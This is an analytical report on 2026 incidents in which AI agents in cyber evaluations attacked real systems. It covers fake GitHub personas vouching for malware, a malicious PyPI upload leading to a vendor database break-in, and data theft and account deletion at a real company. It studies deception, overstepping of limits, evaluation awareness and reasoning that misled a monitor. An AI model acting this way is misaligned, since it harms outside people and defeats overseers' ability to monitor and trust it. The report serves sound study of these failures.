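When an exercise mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality, an agent's conduct is hard to classify, because the seriousness of an act depends partly on what the agent believed was real. The Mythos 5 agent lied when it posted as lbrandt-dev that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. If it thought that all its readers were characters in AISI's exercise, it meant the lie as part of the exercise and deceived outsiders by mistake. If it saw a fair chance that they were outsiders and went ahead anyway, it was reckless. If it knew that they were outsiders, it knowingly deceived real people.

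To show an honest mistake, evaluators need more than the agent's statement that everything is simulated. The agent must also have had fair grounds for thinking so, and it should stop once somebody shows it otherwise. To show recklessness, they need signs that the agent registered the risk and that the risk made little difference to what it did. Knowing deception requires evidence that the agent had settled on the view that the people were real and uninvolved, and then tried to make them believe something false. (An agent that should have noticed the risk but never did is closer to what lawyers call negligence.)

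Evaluators have to infer what a model believes from what it writes, how it answers questions, and whether its behaviour changes when it is given different evidence. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### The mixed picture from July

iTnews quotes a passage from the July agent's reasoning in which it weighed whether its surroundings were real and judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". It nevertheless appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. It seems to have been right about the website and wrong about the people on it.

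A real person can be part of a test. Companies sometimes hire testers to send fake phishing emails to their staff, for example, and the staff are real even though their employer has agreed to the test. If the agent thought that AISI had made a similar arrangement with the maintainer, it was mistaken about having permission, not about whether the maintainer was real.

The evidence that the agent intended to deceive is stronger than the evidence that it thought the developers were real. It planned to delay the second account's endorsement to make it look independent, which makes sense only as a way to mislead readers. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. But it might have done the same if it thought the developers were opponents in the exercise.

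AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. Its analysis up to then gave "a mixed picture". The timing matters because the agent could have started the 34.5-hour run with an honest mistake and realized it later. Its clearest opportunity to do so was Demir's public warning that the code was malware. Such a warning from a stranger would be unusual in a capture-the-flag task, but an agent already convinced that the developers were part of the exercise could have taken him for another character.

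The evidence is also incomplete because AISI saw only summaries of the agent's reasoning. The extract from its technical report that Willison reproduces is labelled "summarised". A summary can preserve a plan, such as when to post the endorsement, but omit a "probably" or a passing doubt. An evaluator needs those signs of uncertainty to tell a mistake from recklessness.

The October investigations make an innocent explanation less plausible. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked even in cases where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. In Anthropic's replays, warnings worked far better before the attack than during it, so the agent seems to have been open to evidence about who the developers were while it was choosing a plan, but much less open once it had chosen one.

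### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic had to revise its own answer to whether its models knew their targets were real. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, wrongly told that they were offline, had attacked real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models seemed to have believed that their targets were simulated, based on their written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation.

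In September, after a longer investigation that also turned up a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose. It now attributes the conduct to two faults:

- *Biased reasoning* means that a model selectively interprets evidence in ways that favour justifying what it is doing.
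- *Recklessness* means that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

A model can reason dishonestly about whether people are real, or knowingly risk harming them, and it can have either fault without the other. An agent could weigh the evidence fairly, conclude that there was a one in three chance of hurting somebody, and carry on. Another could convince itself that nobody was at risk, and would then look innocent to anyone who read only its conclusions.

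### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

The incident that worries Anthropic most is Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 of nearly 1,900. At action 81 it remarked that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real supply-chain attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When outside security scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

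To find out whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1 percent as signs of the real internet, called 72 percent part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

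This comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because the copies lacked the testers' assurance that there was no internet access. A fair-minded reader given that assurance would also need more persuading, but enough evidence could still outweigh it. Suppose the assurance puts the odds of a real internet at 1 to 1,000. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a replica, would multiply those odds by 1,024 (2^10) and make them about even. Twenty such signs would make a real internet about a thousand times likelier than a replica. The signs in the transcript were not fully independent, since anyone building a good replica would fake many of them together, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet or in a replica.

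Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of answers. The share had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It fell even though the model had gathered more evidence in the meantime that the internet was real.

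Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers normally and in 27 percent when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. Anthropic points out that answers that contradict each other cannot all be honest reports of a belief. Even a 5 percent chance of attacking a real service that most Python programmers rely on was far too high a risk to take for a test flag.

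### Rerunning the incident with altered evidence

Unlike reading the model's written reasoning or asking it questions, rerunning it from a chosen action does not depend on its honesty or self-knowledge. Researchers edit what the model has just seen and count what it does next. If a belief that the internet is simulated allows the attack, weakening that belief should make the attack less frequent.

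In reruns of the test, Anthropic added realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificate information, to a tool output just before the point where Mythos 5 had decided on the upload. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

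Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never went ahead by that route in these reruns, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. If the agent had been honestly mistaken, it should have become more cautious as soon as it thought the target might be real. If it had been willing to harm people it knew to be real, it would have ignored the explicit statement too. The results fit better with recklessness, in which the model goes ahead unless it is certain of causing harm.

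Anthropic's fourth method was interpretability, which means examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a short English description. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing to that effect. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not express. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was openly writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

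Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reruns deserve more weight in judging what drove the attack. Relying on written reasoning misled Anthropic in July, while comparing reruns with and without an edit shows what the edit changed, regardless of what the model says about itself. The reruns also have limits, since an edited transcript differs slightly from the original situation and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating a model it had built, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

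### A model that stopped and a model that knew

An internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, gave more thought to whether its environment was real. After its assigned target shut down automatically, it began looking around the internet. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Believing this, it broke into an outside system. It eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

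When the researchers reran the test from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, which makes its behaviour look less like an honest mistake put right. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Evidence that the company was real clearly affected the model, but it rarely drew that conclusion unaided. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

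The agent also quit more readily when the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that instruction, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company it was attacking was real. It had failed to find its flag on the fictional company's system and then came across a business with nearly the same name. When researchers asked in a follow-up question whether this was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89 percent of the time. It also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to something built for the exercise and 25 percent to an unrelated real company.

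The reruns confirm that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unaltered reruns, and adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information without altering anything. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. But the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had.

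| Model | How it described its target | What made little difference | What reliably stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the target was probably real | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | A replica, until it recognised a real company | The company's real name, in most reruns | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
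| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Proof that the business was real | An operator's note forbidding access |

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, is perhaps the closest to an honest mistake. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It tried to give up seven more times. It never called the internet a simulation, and it generally described the outside machines it attacked as part of the exercise. But it never asked whether it had permission, and only 1 percent of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone unconnected with the test.

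### Where the bias comes from, and whom it misleads

Anthropic found no single cause, but training is one candidate. Most training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to assume it is in one. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was in a sandbox, but this habit is dangerous in a model that cannot reliably tell a sandbox from the real world.

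Anthropic had also left out of Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now calls this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 in simulated tests, while a version trained on more such exercises averaged about 2.8. Several older Claude models scored worse, averaging between 4.5 and 6, but Mythos 5 went further in acting on such reasoning.

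Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, another model reads transcripts after the event. This system flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

### Does an attack in a recognised simulation count?

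AISI attached a caveat to its simulations of GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's system card. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it rightly concluded that its targets were fake, AISI wrote, the results would be notably weaker evidence about the real world. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model attacks only when it has concluded that its targets are simulated.
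2. In these tests the conclusion is correct, so the model has no victim to spare.
3. Faced with real people and systems, the model would recognise them as real.
4. Having recognised them, it would hold back.
5. Attacks in a recognised simulation therefore say little about what the model would do to real people.

There is some evidence that agents doubted the people or systems were real. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag replication, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it thought the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. AISI could not yet say how far such suspicions influenced Astra's actions.

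The second premise is true because the targets exist only in the test. It excuses a model that has good reason to conclude that the targets are fake, for example because a supposed human's messages read like a chatbot's. It is a weaker excuse for a model that would have concluded this in any setting.

The argument fails at its third premise. Mythos 5 mistook the real PyPI for a copy, and the internal research model investigated the real internet at length and still mistook it for a replica. When Anthropic replayed that investigation, the model reached the same wrong answer 75 percent of the time. AISI itself raises this objection, noting that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, and that Astra might do the same.

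The fourth premise is only partly true. Mythos 5 and the internal model stopped when they could no longer doubt that their targets were real. But Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after recognising it, and Mythos 5 continued after acknowledging that its target might be real.

Let *s* be the chance that a model takes a real situation for a simulated one, *a* its rate of attack when it thinks the targets are simulated, and *b* its rate when it thinks they are real. Its rate of attack in real situations is then

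*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

The argument assumes that *s* and *b* are both zero. If *a* is 30 percent, *b* is zero and the model mistakes reality for a simulation 10 percent of the time, it attacks in 3 percent of real situations. If it makes that mistake 75 percent of the time, it attacks in about 23 percent. A simulation that the model recognises gives a fair estimate of *a* but does not measure *s*.

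The argument still partly applies to ordinary use. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had falsely told the model that it had no internet access. A customer's agent normally isn't told this, so *s* should be lower. It could still be above zero, because the July agent seems to have mistaken two strangers for part of its exercise even though AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection.

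### When suspicion makes good behaviour unreliable

A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish unprompted evaluation awareness, where a model mentions without being asked that it may be in a test, from prompted awareness, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. They rebuilt a coding assistant so faithfully that the best of the models they tried could pick out the test in only 62 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. But the models found the test easier to spot when the task itself was an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

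Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid if the agent suspects it is not real. If the same kind of task also occurs in real use, it will raise the same suspicion there, so the test remains a fair sample. This is troubling for capture-the-flag tasks, because an agent told to capture a flag will expect an exercise even when some of the people it meets are not part of it.

In Apollo Research's tests, which OpenAI reported in the system card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported and in 50.6 percent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 showed this awareness in 27.7 percent of samples at the second-highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

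Awareness was much less common in OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks, at 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain Astra's better record on these tasks.

All these percentages count only the suspicions a model writes down, and it may have others. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models and puts less incriminating information into it. If the next model writes less often that it might be in a test, testers will have to work out whether it suspects this less often or is leaving more of its suspicions out.

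## Harm: attempts, near misses and real damage

Harm depends on what happens to people and systems outside the test, so evaluators have to establish it separately from the agent's abilities and beliefs. A maintainer who runs a malicious program can have his passwords stolen whether or not the agent that sent it thought he was real.

*Harm caused* is damage that somebody outside the test has suffered, such as stolen data or a deleted account. A *near miss* is an event that caused no such damage but easily could have. *Potential harm is* the damage that would have followed if something had gone differently, and anyone estimating it must state what they assume was different. For the July attack, the estimate is much larger if the assumption is that the maintainer merged the code and the project had a million users than if it is only that he merged the code.

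Capability scores don't measure harm. A cyber range contains no outsiders, so a model can complete it every time without hurting anyone. A model that is better at hacking also doesn't necessarily do more damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of its incidents, attributes the most serious impact to Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved. The attacks relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and parts of a system that required no login. Mythos 5's attack on myNetwork was much more ingenious but gained nothing. Rates of misconduct in simulations don't measure harm either. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions in 82 percent of Mythos 5's simulated capture-the-flag runs, though none of these actions harmed anyone.

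### What "no real-world harm" means in the July case

AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". Its technical report, in the extracts that Willison reproduces, adds "to the best of our knowledge". Both statements describe what AISI found, not necessarily everything that happened. AISI also acknowledges that some actions had "a limited real-world effect, but in contained circumstances". Chaos Labs takes the claim to mean that AISI has identified no *downstream* harm. That wording is better because the agents did affect people outside the test.

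Demir told Reuters that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 summer internships and was looking for GitHub projects to help with, to improve his prospects (Carrier Management, 2026). The agent's second account posed as Lena Brandt, an engineer based in Germany. Some people in the industry judge job applicants by their GitHub activity, so if the maintainer had believed the two accounts, Demir would have seemed to possible employers to have made a false accusation. He lost some time and, for a while, some confidence in his own judgement, which most people would call a small harm.

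Demir's test of the agent's script was also a near miss. The agent briefly controlled the isolated container where he ran the script and, according to Chaos Labs, tried to make its access permanent. Running commands on someone else's machine without permission is normally called a compromise, even if the machine is disposable. If Demir had used an ordinary laptop logged in to GitHub, the agent might have obtained his credentials. AISI's post mentions only that a member of the public opened the code in a secure environment, and omits that the agent gained access.

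AISI also couldn't establish whether the two developers opened the malicious files the agent sent them. Programs that steal passwords usually run without the user noticing, so even if the developers reported no problem, they may have opened the files.

The usual short statement is therefore incomplete. AISI found no sign that the agents had stolen credentials, damaged data or got malicious code to any project's users. But the agents deceived people and took up their time, and one briefly controlled Demir's isolated container.

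### Fifteen machines and one database

Mythos 5's other attack on open-source software, the package it uploaded to PyPI, got further. The agent had found a document inside the fictional company with instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it.

The agent spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. PyPI required an email address, and the agent needed a phone number to register one. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package.

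PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials during the installation, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database.

The 15 installations are therefore a poor measure of the damage. Fourteen were probably routine scans, much like those by the Dependabot containers in July. The other led to a real break-in at a company that the agent had no information about when it uploaded the package. The session ran out of time while the agent was preparing another malicious package, so a longer test might have caused more damage.

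### A real company with a fictional company's name

Opus 4.7's task was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It spent about 1,800 actions unsuccessfully attacking the intended target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. In the most aggressive of the four runs that attacked this company, it did most of the damage in about 100 further actions. It counted 433 users, downloaded all their email addresses, read other user data, found secrets stored in the system, deleted a user's account and copied users' chat histories. It stopped when the company's servers no longer responded.

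Anthropic's July report on this incident covered stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. The deletion of a user account was first reported in September, after a longer investigation. When researchers questioned the model about its actions, it replied that it had probably deleted a real user's record. Early statements about harm deserve some caution because investigators start with whatever they can search fastest.

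The other two incidents caused harm too. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into outside systems with access tokens and passwords. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script before it recognised a real company and stopped. The early version of Opus 4.6 collected credentials from a stranger's machine, changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's private information.

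By July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations its models had attacked, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. If the companies had waited for victims to complain, all of these cases might still count as harmless.

### Skill, luck and human checks

In the July case, Demir and the maintainer stopped the attack. Demir was involved by luck, since he had no duty to review myNetwork and found the malicious code only because he was short of work. The maintainer might have refused the change without him and, according to Infobae, had already refused it once. It also helped that the agent kept changing its story.

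No person had to approve the agent's upload to PyPI. Automatic registration checks delayed the agent for more than a thousand actions, and another automatic system removed the package. The package's name probably also limited the damage. Only the fictional company's document gave a reason to install it, so ordinary programmers were unlikely to do so by accident. A malicious version of a popular package could have reached thousands of machines in the same hour. On the other hand, the agent was lucky that one security vendor's scanner leaked its credentials.

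Chance determined Opus 4.7's victim, because Irregular had picked a name that happened to be close to a real company's. Nobody was watching, and the company's defences were weak enough that the model needed little skill.

Gooding draws a similar contrast between the two attacks on open-source software. In July, the agent had to get past human review, and somebody caught it. On PyPI, it could publish directly, and scanners installed the package before anybody looked at it. The same model, with much the same tendency to plant malicious code, caused very different amounts of damage depending on the route it took.

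Safeguards can also change the outcome without making the model less willing to attempt an attack. Anthropic checked whether the protections customers normally have would have stopped its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on its generally available models would have blocked all three, usually near the start, because they detect capture-the-flag attacks. A second safeguard, which reviews each action an agent takes in Anthropic's coding product, would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. With these protections on, the break-in at the security vendor probably would not have happened.

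### How official definitions would class the three cases

Governments and international bodies have written definitions of an AI incident, mostly to decide what developers must report. These definitions differ in how much harm they require and in how they treat tests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition. It calls an event an "AI incident" if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The definition covers development as well as use, so tests are not exempt.

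The PyPI and Opus 4.7 cases are incidents under this definition. The OECD also runs an automated monitor that classifies news stories, though it warns that the entries do not represent its official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) classes the break-ins as an incident even though they happened during tests, citing harm to rights and property. A later entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says the misconfigured tests "directly caused" the unauthorised access.

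The July case is harder to classify. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) also calls it an incident, describing it as "a realized event" rather than a potential risk. The entry counts the attempt to introduce malicious code as a harm, which blurs the line between incident and hazard. Its better argument is that the false personas harmed the people they deceived. The entry also wrongly says that a British government lab developed the AI, so it should not carry much weight. A more careful reading would treat the deception as a minor incident and the failed supply-chain attack as a hazard to myNetwork's users. For comparison, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026) concerns a model's abilities and possible misuse, and uses the hazard wording, "could plausibly lead to serious harm".

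The European Union's AI Act requires more. A "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The July case probably meets none of these. The PyPI case probably doesn't either, unless the vendor's losses were larger than Anthropic's account suggests. Opus 4.7's attack is the strongest candidate, because the model copied people's email addresses and chats, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. This argument depends on whether EU law covered the company and its users.

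The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives developers five days to make a first report of a "serious cybersecurity breach". That description fits the two break-ins better than anything in the Act's own list of serious incidents. The code does not require incident reports for near misses, but it treats them as a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework.

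The Act excludes research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it runs before release, so whether they are exempt depends partly on what that phrase covers. Legislators presumably had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether the phrase includes a simulation that somebody connected to the internet by mistake. The exclusion is less likely to cover the July case, because Anthropic was already supplying Mythos 5 to selected customers by then.

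California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets a much higher threshold. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, a bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. None of the three cases comes close, and the July code probably wouldn't have either, even if the maintainer had merged it. Supply-chain attacks can cause more than a billion dollars of damage, as NotPetya did in 2017, but NotPetya spread through software that much of Ukraine's business depended on.

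One part of the California definition requires no injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". AISI had not designed its test to elicit deception, so this exception would not apply to the July case. But the agent deceived a maintainer, a student and GitHub, none of whom had developed it, so this part of the definition would not cover its lies, however elaborate. Anthropic also found no attempt to evade oversight in its own incidents.

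The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 came closest to counting near misses. It counted as a "safety incident" a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It did not require any damage to have occurred. AISI had asked for a flag and not for false reviewers, so the July case meets the first condition. It is debatable whether it meets the second, because "critical harm" means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law. All three cases would fall outside the final definition to the extent that it follows California's.

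| Definition | July attack on myNetwork | PyPI package | Opus 4.7 and the real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Arguable; the failed attack is a hazard | Yes | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not | Probably not | Possible, through data protection |
| California "critical safety incident" | No | No | No |
| New York "safety incident", as first passed | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

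Ordinary criminal and data-protection law also applies. The Record notes that Anthropic could face criminal liability under computer misuse laws, and that the extraction of production data creates legal risks for both Anthropic and the company the data came from. A prosecution would be difficult because computer misuse laws generally require that a person knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission, and Anthropic's staff did not know that their model could reach the internet.

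Incident databases have no such thresholds, so they tend to record more. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, files WIRED's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) under three incidents. One of them covers all four Opus 4.7 runs, so an incident in the database corresponds more closely to a victim than to a run.

### Should a failed attempt count as much as a successful one?

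Suppose two agents running the same model submit the same malicious change to two projects. One maintainer reads it carefully and rejects it, while the other is tired and merges it. The agents behaved identically and would presumably do so again, so anyone deciding how far to trust the model has no reason to treat the first case as less serious.

Failed attempts are also useful as warnings. They are more common than disasters, and evaluators who counted only real damage would learn nothing until someone was harmed. An attack that usually fails can still be dangerous if an agent can easily repeat it. Gooding worries that agents could use the July tactics on many repositories at once.

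People who suffer harm have claims that people who narrowly avoid it do not. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked has to deal with copied chats and a missing account. Giving its case the same weight as a refused pull request would misrepresent what happened to its users and make defences impossible to assess. If every attempt counted as a success, a year in which maintainers caught all the malicious code would look as bad as a year in which they caught none. Counting attempts also has practical problems, because an agent that retries after each refusal can produce dozens in an hour.

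Legal systems differ on whether to punish an attempt as severely as a completed crime. In England, the maximum sentence is generally the same for both, while many American states set a lower maximum for attempts.

Evaluators should judge a model's failed attack by why it failed. If it failed because an outsider was careful, the attempt should count in full against the model. An agent that stops of its own accord deserves some credit, but the internal research model stopped in few of Anthropic's reruns, so it is worth checking whether an agent would stop again. If the model's code could never have run, the attempt is weaker evidence of present danger, but the next model may not make the same mistake.

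The attack on myNetwork failed mainly because Demir and the maintainer were careful. So it counts about as heavily against Mythos 5 as the PyPI upload, even though only the upload led to a break-in at a real company.

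## How the results are set against capability thresholds

An attack can count heavily against a model without crossing a capability threshold. Developers set these thresholds in documents called frontier safety policies. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something similar from its signatories.

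A finding can relate to a threshold as a *criterion* or as an *indicator*. A criterion is a condition that a model has to meet to cross the threshold, and an indicator is evidence about whether the model meets that condition. In drink-driving law, having too much alcohol in the blood is a criterion and swerving is an indicator.

A simplified version of the July attack makes a good test case. Without being asked to, an agent opens accounts under false names and uses them to submit working malware to a small open-source project. The maintainer rejects the submission.

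### Cyber thresholds

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, but the company still used the existing levels when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September.

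A model reaches the lower level, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the conditions for the upper level, Critical. Either is enough:

- In "many hardened real-world critical systems", and with no human involved, the model can find unknown flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)
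- Given nothing more than a broad goal, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Neither the High nor the Critical level mentions false identities, and malicious code is a criterion only if it is an exploit. The malware in the test case relies on a person to let it in rather than on a software flaw, so the case fails the first Critical condition. It comes closer to meeting the second, because the agent worked out its own route from a broad goal. But fake reviewers are an old trick, and a small project with one maintainer is not a hardened target. The case is a weak indicator for the High level. The agent ran the whole operation without help, which suggests that such attacks may no longer need many people, but the operation failed.

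The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems, and one for the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks, so even very good malware can't cross a cyber threshold in this policy. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) also listed offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to test for.

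Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition does not include false identities or malware. Either could be an indicator of this capability, but an attack on a small project is not high-impact.

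The EU code has each signatory define its own tiers of risk and sets no threshold itself. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that signatories must assess. One is cyber offence, which covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including help that makes them possible for less capable people. The examples include automatically discovering flaws, generating exploits and scaling attacks. Working malware is therefore an indicator that a developer would have to consider, but it leads to no fixed result.

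### Manipulation thresholds

Two of the four frameworks have no threshold for persuasion or manipulation, where fake identities might matter more. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Under the framework's first version, a model was rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The July agent would not have come near that level, since it made one student doubt himself for a while and failed to convince the maintainer. OpenAI has since included manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for the same four areas as the EU code. OpenAI describes that document as focused on specific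 regulatory obligations.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation either. Google DeepMind's has one for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. The EU code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and lists deception as one way of doing this.

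Fake identities are therefore an indicator under the last two, but the test case falls well short because it involves only one maintainer rather than a large population. Whether he counts as a high-stakes decision-maker depends on the project. The maintainer of a library that runs on most of the world's servers arguably does, even if he works on it in his spare time.

### Loss-of-control thresholds

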